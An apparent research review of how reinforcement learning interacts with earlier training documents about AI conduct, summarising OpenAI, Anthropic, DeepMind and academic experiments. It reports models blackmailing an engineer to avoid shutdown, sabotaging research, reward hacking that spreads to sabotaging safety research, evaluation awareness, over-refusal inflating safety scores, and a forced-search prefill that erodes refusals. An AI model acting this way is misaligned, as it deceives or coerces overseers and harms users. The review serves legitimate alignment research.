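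The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task, averaged over the starting model's outputs rather than the trained model's. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass.

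This is reassuring when a disposition doesn't affect reward, since the closest successful policy doesn't need to change it. It is less reassuring when success requires a different disposition, because then even the closest successful policy must differ from the starting model in that respect. Adding tasks can also increase the distance from the starting model to the nearest successful policy. Each one rules out some policies that passed the earlier tasks, so that distance can only stay the same or grow. A frontier run on nearly a million tasks imposes far more requirements than one pass through a single dataset.

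Harmon and colleagues found less of a contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the released models they compared, forgetting after reasoning training was similar for both methods, so they analysed the two together. The models were trained with different recipes, which makes the comparison less controlled but closer to practice. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether their result holds at frontier scale. They also didn't study methods that learn from attempts by a slightly older version of the model, as large runs often do.

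The number of unchanged weights seems to support the view that reinforcement learning changes a model only gently. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of ten released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, and found that 68.5% to 96% of them had not changed noticeably. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero's very large training run, which lasted more than 8,000 steps, left 86% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged, but it left most weights unchanged when the examples came from the model itself.

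These percentages partly reflect rounding. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate and may later become large enough to show up in the 16-bit version. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a 32-bit format, performance was the same but no weights stayed unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only exaggerates a real tendency of reinforcement learning to avoid changing the weights most important to a network's structure.

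More training also changes more weights. In a run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the unchanged share fell and then seemed to level off at around 80%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that this share falls gradually during training. The 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights that changed number in the tens of billions, more than enough to alter its behavior, though the count alone doesn't show whether they did.

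### Which existing habits reward amplifies

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights habits a model already has, it matters which ones become dominant. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, could trace this because they pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The pretraining text included up to three collections of worked maths solutions, each in a recognisable format. The models then made ten passes through GSM8K with eight attempts per problem, or roughly 600,000 attempts.

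In most runs, one format took over within the first pass and the others nearly vanished. The format that took over was not always the most common one at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the first format and 28% in the second, but ended up using almost only the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of text in the first format, the starting proportions were similar and the second format was still more accurate, but the first took over and overall accuracy fell.

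The idealised model can explain the first result, because a more accurate format earns more reward and can overtake a more common one. It can't explain the second, because the extra pretraining text changed something that didn't show up in the starting proportions or the accuracies. This supports the view that early text has lasting effects, but it also suggests that those effects are hard to predict by testing the base model.

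Model size also affected which answer format came to dominate. The larger models tended to settle on ordinary language, in one case even though it was the rarest format at the start and another was more accurate. Researchers extrapolating from a small experiment might therefore be right that one habit will dominate but wrong about which one.

At its usual strength of 0.001, the KL penalty did little to preserve the losing formats. In the idealised model, a format that is right 10 percentage points more often would gain 100 in log-odds at the optimum, enough to displace the others almost entirely. With a penalty ten times stronger, one of the small models still gave some answers in another format. Removing the penalty made little difference to performance.

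Answer formats are much simpler than dispositions, but the experiment shows that pretraining can influence the outcome of reinforcement learning even when most of the habits it taught are no longer visible afterward.

### Selection or construction

There are two broad interpretations of this evidence. On the selection view, reinforcement learning selects among characters and ways of thinking that the model learned in pretraining. On the construction view, enough reinforcement learning builds new ones that pretraining no longer determines.

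The mathematics of KL-regularised training supports selection, at least formally, because the optimal policy treats the pretrained model as a prior and the reward as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses this result in discussing whether training from human feedback amounts to conditioning a predictive model, and the persona selection model is a more recent, related idea. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this view well, as does the closeness that Shenfeld and colleagues found. If reward only selects, the treated model's early advantage in log-odds survives any amount of shared reward, as it did in the toy example with two possible Assistants.

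The online essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that reinforcement learning can construct new dispositions, not just select among existing ones. Its example is a model that has learned to predict a rude person, a careful person and an honest person. If reinforcement learning only selected among them, the model's written reasoning should still resemble human reasoning. The essay argues that under enough pressure, this reasoning can instead become harder to read and less faithful to how the model reaches its answers. It concludes that weak reinforcement learning may look like persona selection, but that the persona frame no longer holds under strong reinforcement learning. It does not specify where the transition lies or how to measure it.

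Unreadable reasoning is weaker evidence of a changed disposition than it may seem. Writing private notes in a shorthand nobody else can read doesn't change a person's character, and a model might likewise change its notation without treating users differently. But if training can produce reasoning unlike anything in the pretraining text, we can't assume that pretraining still constrains the decisions the model makes in that reasoning.

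Shen and colleagues summarise a parallel dispute in research on abilities. Yue and others hold that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens patterns that are already likely under the base model. Yuan and others find that it combines existing skills into new ones, and Sun and others report both effects. Shen and colleagues' chess models also showed both. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that were already likely.

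A model that gives a move a probability of just under 5% would still try it at least once in eight attempts about a third of the time. The chess results therefore show that selection can reinforce moves well outside the model's most likely choices, and that its effect varies by position. They don't show reinforcement learning creating a move that the model would never have tried.

Over a long attempt, selecting among existing behaviors can have nearly the same effect as building a new one. Suppose training makes every token of a 10,000-token solution 1% more probable. The whole solution becomes 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43, times as probable. A strategy that the pretrained model would never have produced in practice can therefore become routine through small adjustments that each only reweight existing options. Even if each training step changes the model only slightly, the model may be very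 different by the end of a long run.

The selection view seems well supported for the short runs on small models that researchers have examined in detail, and the construction view is most plausible for long runs on agentic tasks. Pretraining text describes few situations in which an AI manages a codebase for hours with imperfect tests. If a model learns how to act in those situations mainly through reward, it may acquire habits that its early character never shaped, yet remain as polite and principled in conversation as before.

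## Two tests near production scale that disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested whether training a model on documents about AI conduct still affects it after reinforcement learning. Both used models and training methods close to those behind their products. In OpenAI's test, the documents made a consistent difference only on questions that closely resembled them. Anthropic found that models that started out better behaved than others remained so throughout the run. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the companies used different documents, rewards and tests.

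### OpenAI's three runs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three training runs that start from a base model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. In the first run, the model trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens). In the second, it trained on the same number of their documents about misbehaving AIs. The third run skipped this step.

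All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team deliberately left out safety training, including training to refuse harmful requests, because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. The finished models scored about the same on hard science questions and programming problems, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behavior.

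The experiment fills two of the gaps in Tice and colleagues' work by using a far more capable model and including reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. OpenAI doesn't state how much reinforcement learning the models received, only that the pipeline imitates the one for production models similar to o4-mini. Budgets for this kind of training have grown since, so the dose was probably smaller than a current frontier model's.

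On Tice and colleagues' own two-option questions, the tests closest to the training documents, the model trained on documents about good conduct did best and the one trained on documents about bad conduct did worst, as expected. However, all three models scored much higher than Tice and colleagues' models, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which have no matching documents.

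Seven further tests measured conduct in conversation. One checked whether replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Another took real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception and had the model write the next reply. On five of the seven tests, models trained on documents about good conduct scored about the same as those trained on documents about bad conduct. The former did better in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the latter did better on a set of hard questions about human well-being.

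The three models did not rank consistently on the agentic tests. Some of these tests measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Others used coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on good conduct did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs, and worst on one about checking long documents. Averaged over the agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

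### Why both kinds of document helped

On every chat test, both models trained on documents did at least as well as the model trained without them, and they did much better on the blackmail test and the questions about well-being. It is much harder to see why stories about bad AIs would help than why stories about good ones might.

Tice and colleagues were similarly surprised when training their small models on documents about bad conduct throughout pretraining led to better answers after fine-tuning. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient, so the model needs less reinforcement learning to learn good conduct. This is plausible because the positive documents, as Tice and colleagues note, often show an AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it. A model trained on either set therefore learns what the dangerous situations look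 like and what the bad option is, and the sets differ mainly in what the AI chooses.

The salience hypothesis does not explain where the good conduct came from, since the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The models may have become better at thinking a situation through, and the documents may already have given them the concepts to recognise a harmful action when they considered one.

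Evaluation awareness is another possible explanation, which OpenAI also raises. A model that has read 230,000 documents about AIs in safety dilemmas may recognise that it is being tested. Both kinds of document would then look helpful, probably most of all in well-known scenarios such as blackmail, without improving the model's conduct elsewhere.

The design also can't rule out that the amount of training, rather than the content of the documents, explains the third model's different results. That model trained on nothing in place of the documents, so it had less training than the other two. A control trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would have helped. The comparison between good and bad documents doesn't have this problem, but it shows no consistent effect outside the two-option questions.

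### What happened during OpenAI's run

The models behaved better on every chat test except blackmail as reinforcement learning went on, even though they were training on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did. The similar final scores on those tests therefore did not result from erosion.

On the two-option questions, by contrast, the scores of the model trained on good conduct and the model without documents stayed level or fell slightly, while the model trained on bad conduct improved at first and then got worse. The gap between it and the other two must therefore have narrowed and then widened, so a retention ratio taken halfway through would have suggested a much weaker lasting effect than one taken at the end. The slight decline in the model trained on good conduct could be mild erosion, but the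 model without documents showed the same pattern.

In the agentic tests, the main problem is probably that the documents' influence did not generalise to tool use, which would leave reinforcement learning no effect to remove. OpenAI therefore concludes that the documents have less influence on tasks further from their subject, and presents the work as early negative results. It covers one dataset, one insertion point and one training run per condition. The researchers remain hopeful about other kinds of document, and say that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

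### Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic's experiments began with a failure in Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of trials of a fictional scenario where an AI agent learns that it will be shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace most of the problem to pretraining. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers argue that in an unfamiliar agentic task, the model relied on what it had learned from pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

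In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good conduct partly to the Claude character and to have had less effect on the model's expectations about other AIs.

The researchers therefore tried to change those expectations with synthetic documents based on Claude's constitution, a text that describes the values and character Anthropic wants its models to have. To produce one large set, Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted documents of each. A fresh instance of Claude checked each draft against the constitution and rewrote it, and a last step scored the results and filtered out weak ones. The documents could criticise the constitution, but they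 were not supposed to show Claude or any other real model behaving badly.

Other documents were stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution. They often described the AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions, and many depicted good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation.

After training on the documents, the models went through fine-tuning on ordinary chat transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues then measured how often they took the harmful action in blackmail and similar scenarios, before any reinforcement learning:

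- Just 14 million tokens of stories reduced the rate significantly.
- A mixed set of more than 300 million tokens cut blackmail from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the set grew to 350 million.
- A large set with more emphasis on positive stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.
- Adding about 12,000 of the stories on psychological health, or 30 million tokens, to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other harmful actions by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

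None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios, and many were about ordinary conversations with users. The training material therefore resembled the test less than in Tice and colleagues' experiment, where the documents and questions describe the same kinds of dilemma. The result also differs from theirs on fiction, which had helped much less. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

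They also improved the fine-tuning examples. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on replies that only avoided the bad action, in scenarios much like the test, reduced misalignment from 22% to 15%. When the replies also reasoned about values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Another dataset contained conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test, and the resulting model did better in a broader automated audit.

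### The lead that lasted

To test whether these gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller models. The baseline had only generic fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The second version trained on the constitutional documents before the same fine-tuning. The other two also trained on the documents, but one was then fine-tuned on high-quality examples of harmless conduct and the other on high-quality answers to questions about the model's own values.

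All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The researchers tested them during the run on agentic scenarios, questions about the constitution and an automated audit. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead on all these tests. They behaved badly less often and did more that was actively admirable. Kutasov and colleagues go further and describe the interaction between the documents and reinforcement learning as positive, and the final model as qualitatively better.

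Comparing the two versions with generic fine-tuning isolates the effect of the documents. The other two versions don't show how much the documents added to high-quality fine-tuning, because no version had that fine-tuning alone. Like OpenAI's third model, the baseline received no unrelated text in place of the documents. Anthropic also didn't train a version on documents about bad conduct, so its experiment can't show whether Claude improved because the documents described good conduct or because they made the subject more salient. OpenAI's results make the second explanation a serious possibility.

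Reinforcement learning that rewards harmlessness supports the disposition that the documents were meant to create. Anthropic chose these environments because they seemed most likely to reduce misalignment. A lead that persists under this kind of reward reveals little about what would happen under others, as the idealised odds model introduced earlier shows. Suppose two models blackmail 65% and 19% of the time. If favourable reward divides the odds of blackmail by ten in both, the rates fall to 16% and 2%, and the better model keeps its lead. If opposing reward multiplies the odds by a hundred, the rates rise to 99.5% and 96%, and the lead is too small to matter. A lead that lasts under favourable reward could therefore vanish in practice under opposing reward, even if the model held the disposition just as firmly.

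The result still shows that favourable reward didn't teach the baseline everything the other versions had learned from documents. In a scaled-down version of post-training that concentrated on alignment data, Anthropic found that the rate of agentic misalignment fell only slightly and soon levelled off, probably because the harmlessness environments were too unlike the agentic tests. In another experiment, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied instructions to harmlessness conversations. Scores on the agentic scenarios improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

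Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in environments that encourage it. They say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and that other developers may get different results with different base models.

Results from Anthropic's released models can't settle the matter either. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Anthropic made many other changes to its safety training over the same period, and no production model has a matched control. Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test.

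### The experiments compared

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Size of o4-mini | Haiku class |
| Documents | AIs choosing well or badly in safety dilemmas | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs |
| Amount | 340 million tokens of either kind | Up to about 350 million tokens across the experiments |
| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Correct answers in mathematics, coding and reasoning | Harmless conduct |
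| Safety training | None | The reinforcement learning itself, plus fine-tuning in some versions |
| Tests | Two-option questions, seven chat tests, agentic tests | Agentic scenarios such as blackmail, questions about the constitution, automated audit |
| Disclosed dose of reinforcement learning | Compute not stated | Compute not stated |
| Result | Expected order on two-option questions, mostly gone in chat, absent on agentic tests | Better starting models kept their lead |

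The best-supported explanations for the disagreement are differences in the documents and the tests. The kind of reward probably matters too, but OpenAI's experiment doesn't show that neutral reward removed a disposition. The missing safety training may also have contributed. The timing and amount of the documents were too similar to explain much.

### Timing and amount

Both companies trained on the documents after general pretraining and before fine-tuning. OpenAI suggests that inserting them earlier might have more lasting effects, and Minder and colleagues' results with early reflections support this. But timing can't explain why Anthropic's documents worked when they were added equally late.

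The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement any better. Anthropic saw benefits from 14 million tokens, a small fraction of what OpenAI used, and its large sets were about the size of OpenAI's. The two base models may differ in size, so the same number of tokens might not affect them equally, but that difference would have to be very large to matter here.

A similar quantity of documents can influence a much larger model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about an invented "quarantine" mode in which AIs may behave badly. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice, with a prompt that placed it in this mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but no documents. The documents also reduced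 the misalignment that models learned from reinforcement learning.

However, the method did not work reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues think it is sensitive to the training settings. If an intervention can work at one size but not reliably at a smaller or larger one, some of the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic could come from details that neither company thought important.

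### The documents

Tice and colleagues made their documents to answer a narrow research question, and OpenAI used them unchanged. Anthropic refined its own documents over many experiments and tested them against the behavior it wanted to change. That alone could explain much of the difference in results.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits by training it on documents and then on example conversations. The team worked for weeks without a positive result, and training on the documents often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could name the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

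Several changes seemed to help. The researchers planned what each document would show, how it would show it and why the trait led to the action. They had a model rewrite weak drafts, and they searched the whole collection for repeated patterns. In one common pattern, a character criticised Gemini and then suddenly changed their mind, which may have taught the model a muddled lesson. The final documents improved conduct on most of the four tests, which differed considerably from the training data, often on top of the gains from fine-tuning. Google DeepMind didn't test each change separately, and the work covers fine-tuning and preference training but not long reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that a disappointing result from one unrefined dataset is weak evidence against the whole approach.

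Anthropic found that quality mattered just as much in fine-tuning data. In the last step of producing the conversations about ethical dilemmas, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misalignment was 19% instead of 1%.

The documents' content matters as well as their quality. Li and colleagues compared a bare set of rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. Tice and colleagues' documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative, so OpenAI's weak result can't come simply from a lack of reasons. But they explain one decision at a time, whereas the constitutional documents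 describe a whole character.

OpenAI's documents also describe other AIs. One document is a film outline about a monitoring system called Astra, and a model could learn what Astra would do without concluding that it would do the same. Many of Anthropic's documents are about Claude by name, which should make that conclusion easier to draw. Even so, the trained models did not fully identify with Claude, since they gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

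Worked examples can also affect how often a model follows a rule. In their fictional world of trading crews, Baines and colleagues replaced every document that showed an AI applying two of the charter's rules with general descriptions of AIs that follow them. The midtrained models then followed those rules less often. A film outline or news feature about an AI's choice may likewise show too little of what the AI would do, step by step, in a task with tools.

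### Missing safety training

Documents and safety fine-tuning seem to work best together. In Li and colleagues' experiments with an email agent that learns it may be replaced, combining them reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither method alone came close to these reductions. OpenAI's models were trained on the documents without any examples of an assistant acting on them.

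This fits Minder and colleagues' idea of persona binding, in which fine-tuning has to attach the assistant to a character the model learned earlier. Training on mathematics and code provides little that would connect the model's own conduct with the characters in the documents. OpenAI's models might therefore have learned about good conduct without applying it to themselves, and a modest amount of safety training might have led them to apply it.

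But safety training doesn't seem to be necessary. Anthropic's documents cut blackmail from 65% to 19% even when the only later training was on generic chat transcripts. Those transcripts came from Anthropic's production training mix and may have included a little harmlessness data, so they were not quite as neutral as OpenAI's post-training. But the drop is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that good documents can produce much of the reduction on their own.

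### The kind of reward

Anthropic's reward favoured good conduct, while OpenAI's mostly did not depend on it. OpenAI's reward may even have favoured dishonesty in places, if a model could pass the tests in some coding tasks by cheating. The impossible coding problems in OpenAI's agentic tests measure this kind of cheating.

Baines and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about indifferent reward. They trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model to assign trading crews, using only cases in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice, so the reward was the same whichever motive the model acted on. They then tested it on cases where the motives conflict. Midtraining on the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34% with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. Under reinforcement learning,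 the models with and without the charter documents both came to prefer profit.

When the model reasoned before answering, midtraining initially had a moderate effect, which shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The model often recalled the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, and then chose the more profitable crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the charter's rules or was ignoring them.

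This makes it plausible that Anthropic's documents would have had less effect after a run on mathematics and code, but it doesn't show that such a run weakens existing dispositions. The 34% and 8% figures come from two training methods, not from one model before and after reinforcement learning. Picking the cheapest crew is also far simpler than applying a charter with several rules, so the model may have learned to favor profit because that was easier to learn. In OpenAI's experiment, the expected order on the two-option questions persisted after a run whose reward was unrelated to those questions.

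### The choice of tests

The two companies' tests overlap only in the blackmail scenario, the kind of test that features most in Anthropic's work, and there documents about good conduct helped at both companies. At OpenAI, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, the model trained on these documents did better than the one trained on documents about bad conduct, and both did substantially better than the model trained on neither. The documents about good conduct helped even though the reward didn't directly favour such conduct.

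Anthropic's agentic scenarios all give the model a chance to do something obviously harmful, such as blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. OpenAI's tests cover some subtler failures, including deceptive replies in ordinary conversations and cheating on a programming task. Documents may teach a model not to commit blackmail more easily than they teach it to admit that a coding problem has no solution. If Anthropic had used OpenAI's tests, its advantage might have looked less consistent.

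The two tests agree on blackmail, but they may differ in whether the models had already seen the scenario. Anthropic tested models whose pretraining ended before it published the scenario, so their pretraining data can't have described it. OpenAI gives no such assurance, and its documents might have helped the model recognise a famous test. That could explain why documents about bad conduct were beneficial.

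Anthropic's questions about the constitution are less closely tied to conduct than its agentic scenarios, so a lasting lead on the questions is weaker evidence. Baines and colleagues found that after a few conflicting examples overturned a model's midtrained motive, the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

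## Cases where reinforcement learning changed model conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic changed the documents a model was trained on and then looked for the effect after reinforcement learning. Other researchers have studied how reinforcement learning itself changes a model's conduct. Their results give some idea of how strongly, and in which direction, reinforcement learning would push against an early disposition, but they don't measure whether the disposition would persist.

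### Rewarding good traits in a twentieth of the run

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI reinforcement-learning run with conversations that reward good character. A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and one of 12 domains, such as health or law. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots brightened within 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' firmware while most are working. The grading criteria favour a reply that avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and prepares a way to undo any change.

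The baseline model started from the same point and used the same compute, but trained only on the standard mix. The runs lasted 200 steps, and the new conversations made up about ten steps' worth of data. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the model trained with the new data scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

The more surprising gains came on 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes, including tests of deception, reward hacking, scheming and health advice. The model with the new data did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

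The reward, rather than the conversations, seems to have caused this. In a control run, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. The control model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven.

In another run, all the new conversations were about health, and the tests covered other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. On coding problems with no honest solution, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline, although none of the health conversations were about code. Another model, whose new data excluded health and science, still gave better health advice than the baseline.

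### How much of the gain is real

Some of the improvement comes from refusing more often. The model trained on the new data refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, while the baseline refused 13.2%. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%, respectively. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on prompts that both answered, and found an average gain of 0.11 across 20 tests.

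Seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits directly. The average gain was 0.20 on those seven and about 0.06 on the other 13. Excluding prompts that either model refused eliminated the gain on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning. This comparison is imperfect because the excluded prompts may be the ones where good conduct mattered most, but it suggests that on some of the most safety-relevant tests the model mainly learned to decline.

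Evaluation awareness could also inflate the results. Sixteen of the 53 tests use data from real ChatGPT traffic or similar sources, which should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. The model with the new data did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37. The tests differ in subject and difficulty, so awareness may not explain the whole gap.

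Oddly, the model also became better at programming. It solved 30.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, against the baseline's 23.4%, although it had trained on slightly less standard data. Careful habits may help with code, or two runs of this kind may differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the intervention. The published error bars would not show such differences, since they cover variation between test items. The breadth of the improvement is more convincing than its exact size, because chance differences between runs could explain a few points on one test but would not easily explain gains in every variant that rewarded good traits and none in the one that rewarded general helpfulness.

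### What this means for early text

If a twentieth of a run can shift conduct this widely, the rest of the mix may matter more than the pretraining text. OpenAI's midtraining experiment also suggests this, since more reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did. The two experiments used different models and shared only some tests, so we can't compare their effect sizes directly. A reward aimed at good conduct also ought to improve conduct more than documents followed by a reward for something else.

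The share of a run's tasks that reward good or bad conduct poorly predicts their influence on the model. In the log-odds model, tasks that make up 5% of a run and favour honesty by 1 point would slightly outweigh the other 95% if those favoured dishonesty by 0.05 points. Effects in real training will not add up so neatly, because they spread unevenly between tasks. But a developer could improve both the treated and the control model by adding a small amount of well-chosen data, and the difference between them would then shrink because the control improved more.

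The same reasoning applies to a small amount of badly designed data. Few developers would deliberately include conversations that reward dishonesty, but a coding environment with a loophole accidentally rewards much the same behavior.

### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had been through the reinforcement learning with good traits, and the other had received no reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

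| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after reinforcement learning with good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as the fine-tuning intended, but the damage spread much less beyond medical advice in the model that had been through reinforcement learning. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on documents about well-behaved AIs did not consistently prevent such spread. Their models were far smaller and their test was different, so the comparison is only weak evidence that conduct learned through reward is harder to undo than conduct learned from text.

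The table can't show that the good traits caused the resistance. A model given the standard run, without the new conversations, might have resisted just as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a large amount of reinforcement learning may entrench some kinds of conduct whatever the data. They repeat the caveat in OpenAI's shorter account of the study, where they call the evidence preliminary.

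A separate test did use the matched baseline, but it involved prompts instead of training. A prompt to act as an incompetent medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and lowered the score of the model with good traits from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful advice helped both models about equally. Jagadeesh and colleagues also call the smaller drop persistence, but it is robustness to prompts.

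They suggest that a model may learn a persona in pretraining, that a little fine-tuning may bring it out only superficially, and that reinforcement learning may then entrench it. If this is right, a long reinforcement learning run could strengthen the character a model acquired in pretraining, whether good or bad, as long as the reward doesn't push against it. None of these experiments varied the model's starting character, so the idea remains untested.

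### Learning to cheat, and then worse

MacDiarmid and others (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that training on a narrow reward can lead to wider misconduct, just as it can lead to wider good conduct. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models first learned about reward hacks from documents, then went through reinforcement learning in environments where such hacks worked. They reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the reward, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

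The timing suggests that learning to cheat changed the model's conduct more generally, although both changes appeared in one run and may have a common cause. The mitigation is better evidence, and resembles inoculation prompting, a method from Wichers and others in which the training prompt tells the model to misbehave. Models trained this way are less likely to misbehave once the instruction is removed. MacDiarmid and others found that an intervention of this type reduced the wider misconduct that reward hacking otherwise produced.

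How far reward hacking spreads to other behavior depends on more than which actions earn reward. Under the persona selection model, an unrequested hack is evidence that the Assistant is a character who cheats, but if the prompt requested the hack, it is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions.

Rewarding cheating on code could undermine an early disposition toward good conduct, even on subjects the run never touched. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a mathematics and coding run is neutral just because its tasks have no moral content. But cheating doesn't automatically cause this damage, and a developer may be able to prevent much of it by changing a few words in the prompts.

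Early training text also contributed to these results, since the documents described which hacks existed. A treated model whose pretraining included detailed accounts of how AIs cheat might therefore find the loopholes sooner, even if every account condemned the cheating. Because the experiment supplied both the knowledge and the loopholes, it shows what can happen in a run where hacking is easy to discover, but not how common such runs are.

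### Safety lost while learning to search

In both of these studies, the reward bore directly on good or bad conduct in at least some tasks. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, instead studied a reward that seems harmless. They trained instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions using a search engine. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model used the right format. The models were Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and the runs lasted 200 steps.

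Yang and colleagues then gave the models harmful requests, such as how to launder money, and had another language model score the safety of their refusals, answers and search queries from 0 to 100. On ordinary prompts, the training had almost no effect on refusal scores, which were about 92 before and after for the Qwen models and 96 to 97 for Llama. The trained Qwen model typically turned the request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of money laundering. But over half of Llama's queries were still harmful when it could search the web.

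A much larger change appeared when the model was made to search before it could refuse. Either the user asked it to begin its reply with "I need to search for more information", or the researchers wrote the opening of the reply themselves. In one example, the instruction-tuned Qwen model still made a safe search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful searches in a row, each about a different step of the laundering. Yang and colleagues report that the safety of search queries fell by up to 68.6% in Qwen and 69.6% in Llama relative to the instruction-tuned models.

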